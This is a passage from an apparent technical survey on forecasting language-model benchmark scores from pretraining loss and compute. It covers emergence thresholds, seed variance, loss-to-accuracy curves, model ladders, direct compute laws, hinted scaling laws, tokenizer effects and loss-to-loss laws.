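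Du and colleagues replied with two continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. One was the probability assigned to the correct option, which stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), where lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. If the four answers are equally common, a model that always picks A with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The models Du and colleagues tested did no better than 0.75 until they crossed the threshold.

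They made a similar point about the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as the values suggest, then only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smaller models' scores improved smoothly without the models getting better at the tasks.

This reply shows only that, on these two exams, the jump doesn't come from marking answers simply right or wrong. The question remains open for GSM8K, where Du and colleagues tested no continuous metric. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is strongest there, because GSM8K requires an exact final answer after a chain of reasoning. The correlations suggest that GSM8K scores were already rising before loss fell to 2.2, by amounts too small to notice on a chart. If the lowest-scoring share f of checkpoints were in random order and the rest in perfect order, Spearman's coefficient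 would be about −(1 − f³). MMLU's −0.804 corresponds to 58% of checkpoints in random order, but GSM8K's −0.975 corresponds to only 29%. Since the checkpoints were the same and the thresholds similar, the difference probably reflects early improvement on GSM8K.

The two explanations can also both be true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model that gradually learns several prerequisites and then combines them into a new mechanism, while the benchmark records only the final pass or fail. An accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether this happened or whether a skill improved smoothly until it crossed the pass mark.

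For forecasting, a smooth metric is useful only if it indicates when accuracy will start to rise. The loss on correct answers often doesn't, because a model can raise the probability of right and wrong options together. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that as models grew, loss on MMLU improved about 48 times as fast as accuracy in relative terms. At that ratio, a 48% fall in loss would accompany a rise in accuracy from 25% to 25.25%.

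### Thresholds in a controlled recall task

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the loss threshold on data they fully controlled. They trained small transformers, the main one with 2.4 million parameters, to continue sequences of five-number vectors. A hidden rule generates each sequence, and each training example interleaves pieces of several sequences, with labels showing which sequence each piece comes from. In the test, the model sees a label again and has to resume that sequence.

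To predict the first vector after the label, the model must recall what the label refers to. It can predict the second by inferring the sequence from the first. The models learned to predict the second vector much earlier, although a person would probably find using the label easier. The ability to predict the first vector appeared late and abruptly.

Models of four sizes acquired these abilities at different times but at similar losses. The losses are squared errors, so they can't be compared with losses in nats. The first-vector ability appeared at about 0.065, and the second-vector ability began to appear at just over 0.1. In one version of the test, the smallest model acquired the first-vector ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did. The change was abrupt even under a continuous metric, which supports Du and colleagues' similar finding. The results also show that two parts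 of one task can have different thresholds.

Daniels and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They asked it to translate from English to Spanish after two examples, with the languages labeled only "X" and "Y". Its accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while its accuracy on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. The gap between the two accuracies disappeared when the labels were "English" and "Spanish". The model could already translate before the jump, but it could not yet infer from the examples that it was supposed to.

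Gu and colleagues, as summarized by Berti and colleagues, offer a possible reason for thresholds. They mixed made-up biographies into web text and found that below a critical share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. In their explanation, training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most. Rare facts reduce it too little to be learned until the model is large enough or the facts are common enough, and then the model learns them quickly. The critical frequency is lower for larger models. This explanation suggests that a threshold depends on the data mix as well as on the task.

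### Identical runs with different abilities

Du and colleagues trained each of their main models only once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. One experiment trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

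As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. A developer who trains one model per size would instead see a sudden jump at whichever size first happened to produce a success. The successful group appeared only once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and most runs at that size still failed. Runs still split into successful and failed groups when exact match was replaced with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

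Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two finished Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset their last attention layer and output layer, and trained them further on news mixed with MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mix. With 5% MMLU data, nearly all copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU data.

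The copies' losses on MMLU questions also fell into separate groups, but their training losses formed a single smooth peak, so the training losses did not show that some copies could answer the questions and others could not. This is a serious problem for the idea that loss determines ability. However, the failing copies scored below chance because they did not produce valid answers at all. After an artificial reset, the copies therefore varied at random mainly in whether they learned the multiple-choice format, not in whether they had the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

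Small models show similar randomness in ordinary pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when the model learned the attention patterns they require.

Near a threshold, a forecast should give the probability that a run acquires the ability as well as an expected score. Suppose 30% of runs acquire the ability and score 80%, while the rest score 2%. The expected score is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 2% = 25.4%, which hardly any run would get. Neither Zhao and colleagues' experiments nor the Pythia runs show whether scores still vary widely between runs in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and developers are unlikely to repeat such large runs often enough to find out.

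### Equal loss, unequal ability

The way models are trained can cause more systematic differences in ability at the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations and measured how well it identified hidden features of the text's grammar.

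One comparison used a 235-million-parameter model trained normally and another trained with an extra objective designed to damage its usefulness without raising its loss. It also included a hypothetical lookup table whose only internal representation is the correct probability of each word.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
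| Training with the damaging objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss but the worst scores. Liu and colleagues also found that scores improved when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and that larger models with almost the same loss scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher, depending on the dataset. They link these gains to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change slightly. Ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions, and larger models have flatter ones available.

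Du and colleagues respond that Liu and colleagues' result applies to models close to the lowest possible loss, whereas large language models are far from it. They add that Liu and colleagues tested models after extra training, while they used prompts. Both distinctions are fair. When every model is near the lowest possible loss, loss varies too little to rank them. The result disproves a general rule that equal loss means equal ability, but it provides little evidence about the middle of a normal pretraining run.

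Evidence from real text is harder to dismiss. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and another was also trained on 20% English. The two versions had almost identical perplexity on held-out text in the new language, but their benchmark scores differed by up to seven points. The version without English lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt within 2,000 steps, but the difference became large enough to affect its benchmark answers only at around step 3,000.

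Berti and colleagues take this as a direct contradiction of Du and colleagues, but the two versions trained on different data, and Du and colleagues claimed equal scores only for a fixed corpus. That condition fails when a developer changes the data late in a run.

### Forecasting from above a threshold

A developer can locate a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Used as a scaling ladder, Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models would have given useful curves for eight datasets but flat lines for MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K. The largest of these runs used about 9 × 10^21 operations. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used only three times as many over its whole run and crossed the threshold, so extending the flat lines would have given the wrong forecast for it.

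Within a single run, checkpoints with a loss above the threshold also can't show where the threshold is. If a checkpoint has a loss of 2.4 and scores 25% on MMLU, the threshold could be at 2.2, at 1.9 or at a level the run will never reach. Testing more early checkpoints doesn't narrow this down, because the score is constant above the threshold. A forecast that the loss will end at 2.0 helps only if the threshold is already known from an earlier model trained on the same data. No such model exists for abilities that first appear at a loss lower than any model has reached. Du and colleagues caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales, and their data can't show whether there are.

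Other measurements at the same checkpoint may still detect an ability that the metric misses. A more informative prompt revealed OLMo 2's translation ability early, and fine-tuning can do the same for other abilities. Signs inside the network may also appear before the ability does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* compares an internal precursor with a rule based on loss, across training runs that differed only in their seeds. Both predicted the order in which runs would acquire an ability about equally well, with a correlation of 0.977 for the precursor. But the precursor typically gave 975 steps of warning, while the loss rule gave 50 even under the most favourable assumptions. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared, so a precursor at step 8,430 would suggest that the ability will appear near step 10,000. In two new training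 setups, the predicted intervals contained the actual step in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10 runs. To use this method, a developer has to know which precursor goes with which ability, so it is most practical for abilities that small models can already learn.

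## Converting a predicted loss into a benchmark score

Once some models score above chance on a benchmark, a developer can fit a curve that turns loss into an expected score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Test the smaller models on the benchmark and record each one's loss and score. Checkpoints saved during their training can supply more pairs.
2. Choose a type of curve.
3. Adjust the curve's constants until its scores are as close as possible to the measured ones, usually by minimizing the squared differences.
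4. Insert the large model's predicted final loss and read off the score.

The type of curve matters a lot, because the large model's loss is normally lower than any loss used in the fit.

### Logistic and exponential curves

The most common choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing and b + a is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises there. The formula assumes that weak models score at the level of guessing, that scores level off for strong models, and that the curve is symmetric about L₀.

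Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed an exponential curve for the error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate of a very weak model, while k and γ set how quickly the error falls. Since perplexity is e^L, the formula is also a power law in perplexity. Like the logistic curve, it has a minimum score for weak models, but it doesn't level off near a perfect score. The error falls faster as loss drops, and stops falling only because the loss cannot go below its irreducible level.

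At high losses a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so results from small models may not be enough to tell which form is right. The table uses a logistic curve with made-up constants for a four-option test (b = 25%, a = 75%, k = 4, L₀ = 2.5) and an exponential curve chosen to match it at losses of 3.5 and 3.0.

| Loss | Score, logistic | Score, exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
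| 3.0 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 2.75 | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| 2.5 | 62.5% | 84.3% |
| 2.25 | 79.8% | above 100% |

If the best small model has a loss of 2.75, the two curves differ by less than 3 points over the range of observed losses, and noise could easily hide that difference. At a loss of 2.5, they differ by 22 points.

Some tasks follow neither curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves can cover tasks that improve, plateau and get worse with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found a close fit to a linear trend in only a minority of cases.

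### Averages are easier than single tasks

Gadre and colleagues tested the exponential curve on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of three web datasets. They used smaller models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, to predict the larger models' average error rate over 17 tasks. The predictions for the three datasets were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the actual error rate.

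Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of the actual rate. For a model with a true error rate of 30%, an 82% miss would be about 25 percentage points. Forecasts of an average over many tasks are presumably more accurate because the irregularities of individual tasks cancel out.

The 0.05% error was also partly luck, since it rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the loss-to-score fit. Fitting the score curve took about 11 times as much compute as fitting the loss law. They chose the 17 tasks because small models already scored at least 10 points above chance on them, so the result applies to fairly easy benchmarks.

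### Task loss as a middle step

To forecast single tasks, many developers replace the loss on general text with task loss, which is measured only on the benchmark's correct answers. This excludes the huge amount of unrelated text that general loss averages over. Meta used task loss for Llama 3, first predicting it from compute and then predicting accuracy from it. Task loss usually improves smoothly even while a model's accuracy is at chance, so very small models can still help developers predict task loss from compute.

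In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure task loss in bits per byte. For example, one HellaSwag question describes a dog running around to avoid a bath. They give the model the question followed by the correct ending, in which a woman gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and count the loss only on the ending.

The same calculation gives the accuracy. The testing software computes the loss of every option and counts the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Small models can handle this format, but models need several billion parameters before they can reliably answer with a letter.

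### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues used task loss to forecast the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models at the end of their main pretraining phase, before mid-training. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. The team's ladder consisted of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a separate run at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter for each size. Together, the 16 runs used less than 1% of the two target models' combined compute.

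For each benchmark, the team first fitted a Chinchilla-style law to the 16 final task losses. It then fitted a logistic curve to about 1,400 pairs of task loss and accuracy from checkpoints throughout the ladder. To reduce noise, it dropped the first tenth of each run and averaged neighbouring checkpoints. It also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the curve sensible when the small models score barely above chance.

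| Benchmark | 7 billion, predicted | 7 billion, actual | 13 billion, predicted | 13 billion, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
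| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The errors average 1.1 points on the first four benchmarks, ranging from 0.3 to 2.1, and 6.9 points on the other four. Both stages erred on the two ARC benchmarks, where the law predicted too high a task loss and the logistic curve gave too low an accuracy even for the true loss. On Social IQa, the two stages' errors were in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

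To spot unreliable predictions before the large run starts, Bhagia and colleagues propose measuring how much task loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two left out of the main results, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the logistic curve's error for the 7-billion-parameter target. But the correlation depends largely on WinoGrande, one of the two extra benchmarks, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation is only about 0.33.

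Their results also show that task loss doesn't always give a better forecast than loss on general web text. When they used general loss instead, the average error over the eight benchmarks fell from 5.9% to 3.0% of the actual score for the smaller target, and from 6.1% to 5.4% for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge, the error for the smaller target fell much further, from 16.9% to 1.4%. They kept task loss because it worked better on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most.

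Another option is to learn how much weight to give the loss on each token. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does this for a validation text by alternating between fitting a logistic curve and adjusting the weights to reduce the curve's errors. On larger open models not used in the fit, its reported squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 4 points on MMLU with weighted loss, 15 with plain average loss and 18 with loss on the correct answers. On HellaSwag, plain average loss did slightly better than weighted loss.

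### Fitting only where models beat chance

*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step method called FLP. The first step fits a power law from compute to general validation loss, using finished models of every size. The second fits a straight line from that loss to the benchmark score, using only checkpoints that score at least 5 points above chance.

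Using intermediate checkpoints provides much more data for fitting the curve from loss to benchmark score. Only three of the 12 small models had enough compute to beat chance on most benchmarks by the end of training, and three points are too few for a reliable curve. But each run saved up to 30 checkpoints, so a few successful runs could supply dozens of loss-score pairs. Models still at chance remain useful for fitting the compute-to-loss law, since their loss falls smoothly.

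FLP was fitted to models with at most 3 billion parameters. It predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on six benchmarks within 5% of their actual values, and a 13-billion-parameter model's within 10%. FLP converts loss to score with a straight line, which has no floor or ceiling, so it gives scores below chance for weak models and would eventually exceed 100%. Chen and colleagues also tried logistic curves, but the line predicted better, probably because the target models' scores were still well within the rising part of the curve.

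FLP relies on mid-run checkpoints lying on the same curve as finished models. Du and colleagues found that they mostly do, but *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports exceptions. At the same training loss, models trained with a cosine schedule always scored lower on GSM8K than models trained at a constant learning rate, and smaller models could outscore larger ones on C-Eval. When Xu and colleagues used the loss-based approach to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores, the error averaged 5.3 points over eight benchmarks and reached 9.4 on GSM8K.

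### Why wrong answers matter

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, whereas accuracy depends on whether any wrong answer has a higher probability. A model can therefore give the right answer more probability than before and still get the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice accuracy to this difference.

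Suppose a test has two questions with four options each. A small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 on both, and a larger model gives it 0.45. The table shows two ways the larger model could divide the remaining 0.55 among the wrong options.

| Model | Question | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Each other wrong answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Correct |
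| Small | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Wrong |
| Larger, first case | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Correct |
| Larger, first case | 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Correct |
| Larger, second case | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.025 | Wrong |
| Larger, second case | 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.025 | Wrong |

The task loss falls from 0.92 to 0.80 nats in both cases, but accuracy rises from 50% to 100% in one and drops to zero in the other. A correct result is guaranteed only when the right answer has more than half of the probability.

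Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect question by question in five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options, the share of such questions fell to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong reduced the share further. They got similar results on other benchmarks.

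They argue that these fluctuations don't simply average out over a benchmark, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. That is true, but the ladder predicted MMLU scores to within a point, which shows that the average can be quite regular even when the individual questions are not.

One possible remedy is to include the wrong answers in the loss. When Bhagia and colleagues tried this, the new loss tracked accuracy more closely on some benchmarks, but it was harder to extrapolate, and the error on MMLU rose from about 1% to between 18% and 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question. Wrong answers tend to gain probability along with the right one, but the amount varies by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has yet shown that such trends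 extrapolate well.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

A benchmark also mixes easy and hard questions, so a curve that predicts accuracy from average loss can be wrong. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is e^(−loss). Two questions with a loss of 1.55 each give an expected accuracy of 21%. If the losses are instead 0.1 and 3.0, the average is still 1.55, but the expected accuracy is 48%. One curve can describe a set of questions accurately only if their losses are similar.

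Clustering-On-Difficulty, the method that Xu and colleagues developed at ByteDance and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore fits a separate curve to each group of similar questions. Every small model answers every question 100 times, and the software records how often it succeeds. With eight small models, each question has a profile of eight success rates. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar profiles, and for each group the team fits accuracy to training compute C:

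accuracy = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a/C^b − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, c allows for a ceiling below 100%, and a and b control how the score rises. The team discards groups whose accuracy barely grows or whose fitted ceiling is too low, then extrapolates the rest. The remaining groups covered 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of those in BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

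The last stage uses a smooth curve to estimate the score on the whole benchmark from the score on these predictable questions. The curve passes through 0% and 100% and fits the results of existing models. The forecast can therefore include questions that every small model fails, provided that success on them still correlates with success on the predictable ones.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error averaged 1.55 points over eight benchmarks and never exceeded 2.68. The best simpler method, which fitted one exponential-type curve from compute to accuracy for each benchmark, averaged 3.10. However, much of the advantage depended on one clustering algorithm. With four alternatives, the average error was between about 2.5 and 3.4 points, hardly better than without clustering. Xu and colleagues also reused the groups to forecast the scores of a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion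 active parameters, where the average error was 3.1 points and the largest was 8.1.

### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip loss altogether. Their law, in a paper that also appeared at ICLR 2026, has only two constants:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Suppose a model scores 40% and α is 0.2. The left side, −ln(0.40), is then 0.916. Ten times the compute multiplies this by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, which gives 0.578 and a score of 56%. Two more tenfold increases raise the score to 69% and then 79%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The law assumes that unlimited compute would give a perfect score, although some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions.

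The team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. It fitted the law to runs with 20 tokens per parameter and at most 6 × 10^21 operations, excluding scores less than 5 points above chance. It then used the law to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K.

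In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-stage methods that first predicted task loss had errors of 4.4 points with a linear mapping and 4.7 with a logistic one. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors building up over the two stages. Xu and colleagues also found that the direct route is better, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite, as did Bhagia and colleagues.

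The direct laws that did worse were at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used a plain power law, which puts no upper limit on the score. Bhagia and colleagues combined their two formulas into one with seven constants and had only 16 runs to fit it to. In principle, if the recipe and the tokens per parameter are fixed, compute determines a finished model's loss, so loss adds nothing to a forecast of its score. In practice, using loss lets a developer draw on extra data from checkpoints and from models that score at chance.

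If the ratio of tokens to parameters isn't fixed, the direct law needs a separate term for each, like the Chinchilla law. This version had an average error of 1.8 points on runs that were larger or had more tokens per parameter than those in the fit. But no direct law uses the loss of the run in progress, so the score forecast stays the same even if the run falls behind its expected loss curve. This is a serious drawback for a team deciding whether to continue a run.

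### Hints for models that score near zero

When nearly all the small models fail a benchmark, a direct law has nothing to fit. In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, proposed making the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help H, much as they do with compute. The researchers therefore fit one logistic curve to both:

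score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)))

A further constant stops the prediction from falling below a minimum score. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original benchmark.

They tested this on Marin's Delphi ladder, in which every model below 10^22 operations scores 2% or less on GSM8K. Using models with at most 10^20 operations and help from a stronger model that could see the solution, they forecast the 25.9% score of the 10^23-operation model to within 3 points. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, training extra copies of each small model with different random seeds reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3.

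The method needs worked solutions, and the version used for this forecast also needs a stronger model with the same tokenizer. Hiding words or cutting off the solution is simpler. On Delphi, each of these alone gave poor forecasts beyond a tenfold increase in compute, one too low and the other too high, but their average did well.

### How the methods compare

The table lists the largest target in each main test. Distance is the target's compute divided by the compute of the largest run used in the fit.

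| Method | Target size (parameters) | Distance extrapolated | Tasks | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential curve, Gadre and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 24 times | Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Model ladder, Bhagia and colleagues | 13 billion | 200 times | 8 multiple-choice benchmarks | 4.2 points on average, 11.1 at most |
| FLP, Chen and colleagues | 13 billion | 10 times | 6 benchmarks, including code | Within 10% of the score |
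| Clustering-On-Difficulty, Xu and colleagues | 70 billion | From eight smaller models, starting at 122 million parameters | 8 benchmarks, including mathematics and code | 1.6 points on average, 2.7 at most |
| Direct law, Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion | 6.7 times | 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and code | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at most |
| Hints, van Adrichem and colleagues | 25 billion | 1,000 times | GSM8K | Under 3 points |

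The methods can't be ranked by these errors, because the tests differ so much. The direct law's average error is half that of the model ladder, but the ladder extrapolated 30 times as far. Clustering-On-Difficulty has the best results on a large model, but its developers compared clustering algorithms and formulas by their error on that same model. Bhagia and colleagues judged their design choices the same way. A developer making a real forecast can't do this, because the large model's score isn't known yet.

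Most of these benchmarks are also easy by current standards. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026) noted that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. The hinting experiments, which used families of released models, have since covered AIME mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across these tests and GSM8K, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 with an ordinary logistic curve.

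## Whether a conversion holds for other data, tokenizers and architectures

When Xu and colleagues reused their groups of questions to forecast a mixture-of-experts model, the average error doubled. Fitting a new mapping requires training and benchmarking another ladder of small models, so developers have good reason to keep an old one when they change the training recipe, but how safe that is depends on what they changed.

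### Putting losses in the same unit

Changing the tokenizer changes the unit of loss, because loss is averaged over tokens and the new tokens are different pieces of text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) uses the example "Where's my tiramisu?", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into seven tokens. Suppose a model using that tokenizer gives each correct token a probability of 0.4. The table compares it with a second model that gives the whole sentence the same probability but uses a made-up tokenizer that splits it into five longer tokens.

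| | Seven tokens | Five tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 6.41 nats (9.25 bits) | 6.41 nats (9.25 bits) |
| Loss per token | 0.92 nats | 1.28 nats |
| Bytes per token (20 bytes in all) | 2.86 | 4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.463 | 0.463 |

The two models predict the sentence equally well, but the second has a 40% higher loss per token. A mapping fitted to models like the first, using loss in nats per token, would forecast much too low a score for the second. Measuring loss in bits per byte avoids this error.

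The tokenizer also affects how much a model learns. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two 268-million-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens, one with a tokenizer that split Nepali words badly and one with a repaired version. The repair lowered the loss on Nepali from 0.4080 to 0.3899 bits per byte. The repaired tokenizer makes longer tokens, so its model was also trained on more text. Two runs with equal token counts may therefore have used different amounts of text.

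Bits per byte has a bias of its own. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, demonstrate it with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model pays log₂ V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens, so

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

In an untrained model, a larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens needed to encode a text, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, the untrained model's loss in bits per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Loss can also differ between tokenizers with the same vocabulary size. For two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, the untrained models' losses differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

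Trained models are a fairer test. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 models that had the same layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but with different tokenizers. For each benchmark, they compared the models' bits per byte on the benchmark's text with their scores. If bits per byte predicted scores well, the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.30 on GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming benchmarks, and +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar.

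Noise partly explains why the correlations are weak. Across tokenizers, the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they do between repeated runs. If those are ratios of standard deviations, even a perfect measure of ability would correlate at only about 0.55 with the noisiest score and 0.91 with the least noisy. But BLiMP had the weakest correlation even though its score was the least noisy. The result applies to models of similar ability, so bits per byte may still distinguish a weak model from a strong one.

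Schaeffer and Koyejo also explain how a tokenizer can change task loss without changing accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, the loss on the correct answer is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the total probability the model gives to the listed options, and the second on the right answer's share of that total. Suppose a model gives the four options a combined probability of 0.2, half of it to the right answer. The loss is 2.32 + 1 = 3.32 bits. If another tokenizer raises the combined probability to 0.4 and the right answer still gets half, the loss falls to 2.32 bits, but the model is no better at choosing among the options. In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy. It is therefore risky to reuse a mapping from task loss to accuracy with a new tokenizer, even if the loss is measured in bits per byte.

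### The choice of validation text

Even with a common unit, the loss depends on the text it is measured on. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on different datasets, and plotted benchmark scores against loss on two validation texts, web text from C4 and code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training dataset gave higher scores at the same validation loss. CoQA tests question answering in a conversation.

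| Benchmark | Loss measured on web text | Loss measured on code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | C4 and RedPajama equal | C4 better |
| CoQA | RedPajama better | C4 better |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns. The reversal probably occurs because RedPajama includes code from GitHub, while C4 has very little. A model trained on C4 must be larger or train longer than one trained on RedPajama to reach the same loss on code, which also makes it better at English. Anyone comparing models from different companies by their loss on one shared text faces the same problem.

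### Loss-to-loss laws

A more systematic approach is to measure how loss on one text relates to loss on another. Suppose both follow power laws in compute, with different constants:

L_x = E_x + A/C^a and L_y = E_y + B/C^b

Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives

L_y = E_y + K × (L_x − E_x)^κ

where κ = b/a and K = B/A^κ. Compute has dropped out. If κ is 1.2, for example, halving the reducible loss on the first text multiplies the reducible loss on the second by 0.5^1.2, or about 0.44. Researchers call this a loss-to-loss law. When the second text is a benchmark's correct answers, the law predicts task loss from validation loss.

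In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a training recipe change this law. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, typically 200 to 800 for each recipe. Their own models were a Llama transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. They trained both on C4, FineWeb-Edu (web text filtered for educational value) and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text, with two tokenizers. They also included publicly released GPT, Llama and Mamba models. For each comparison, they changed one factor, kept the other main factors fixed, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

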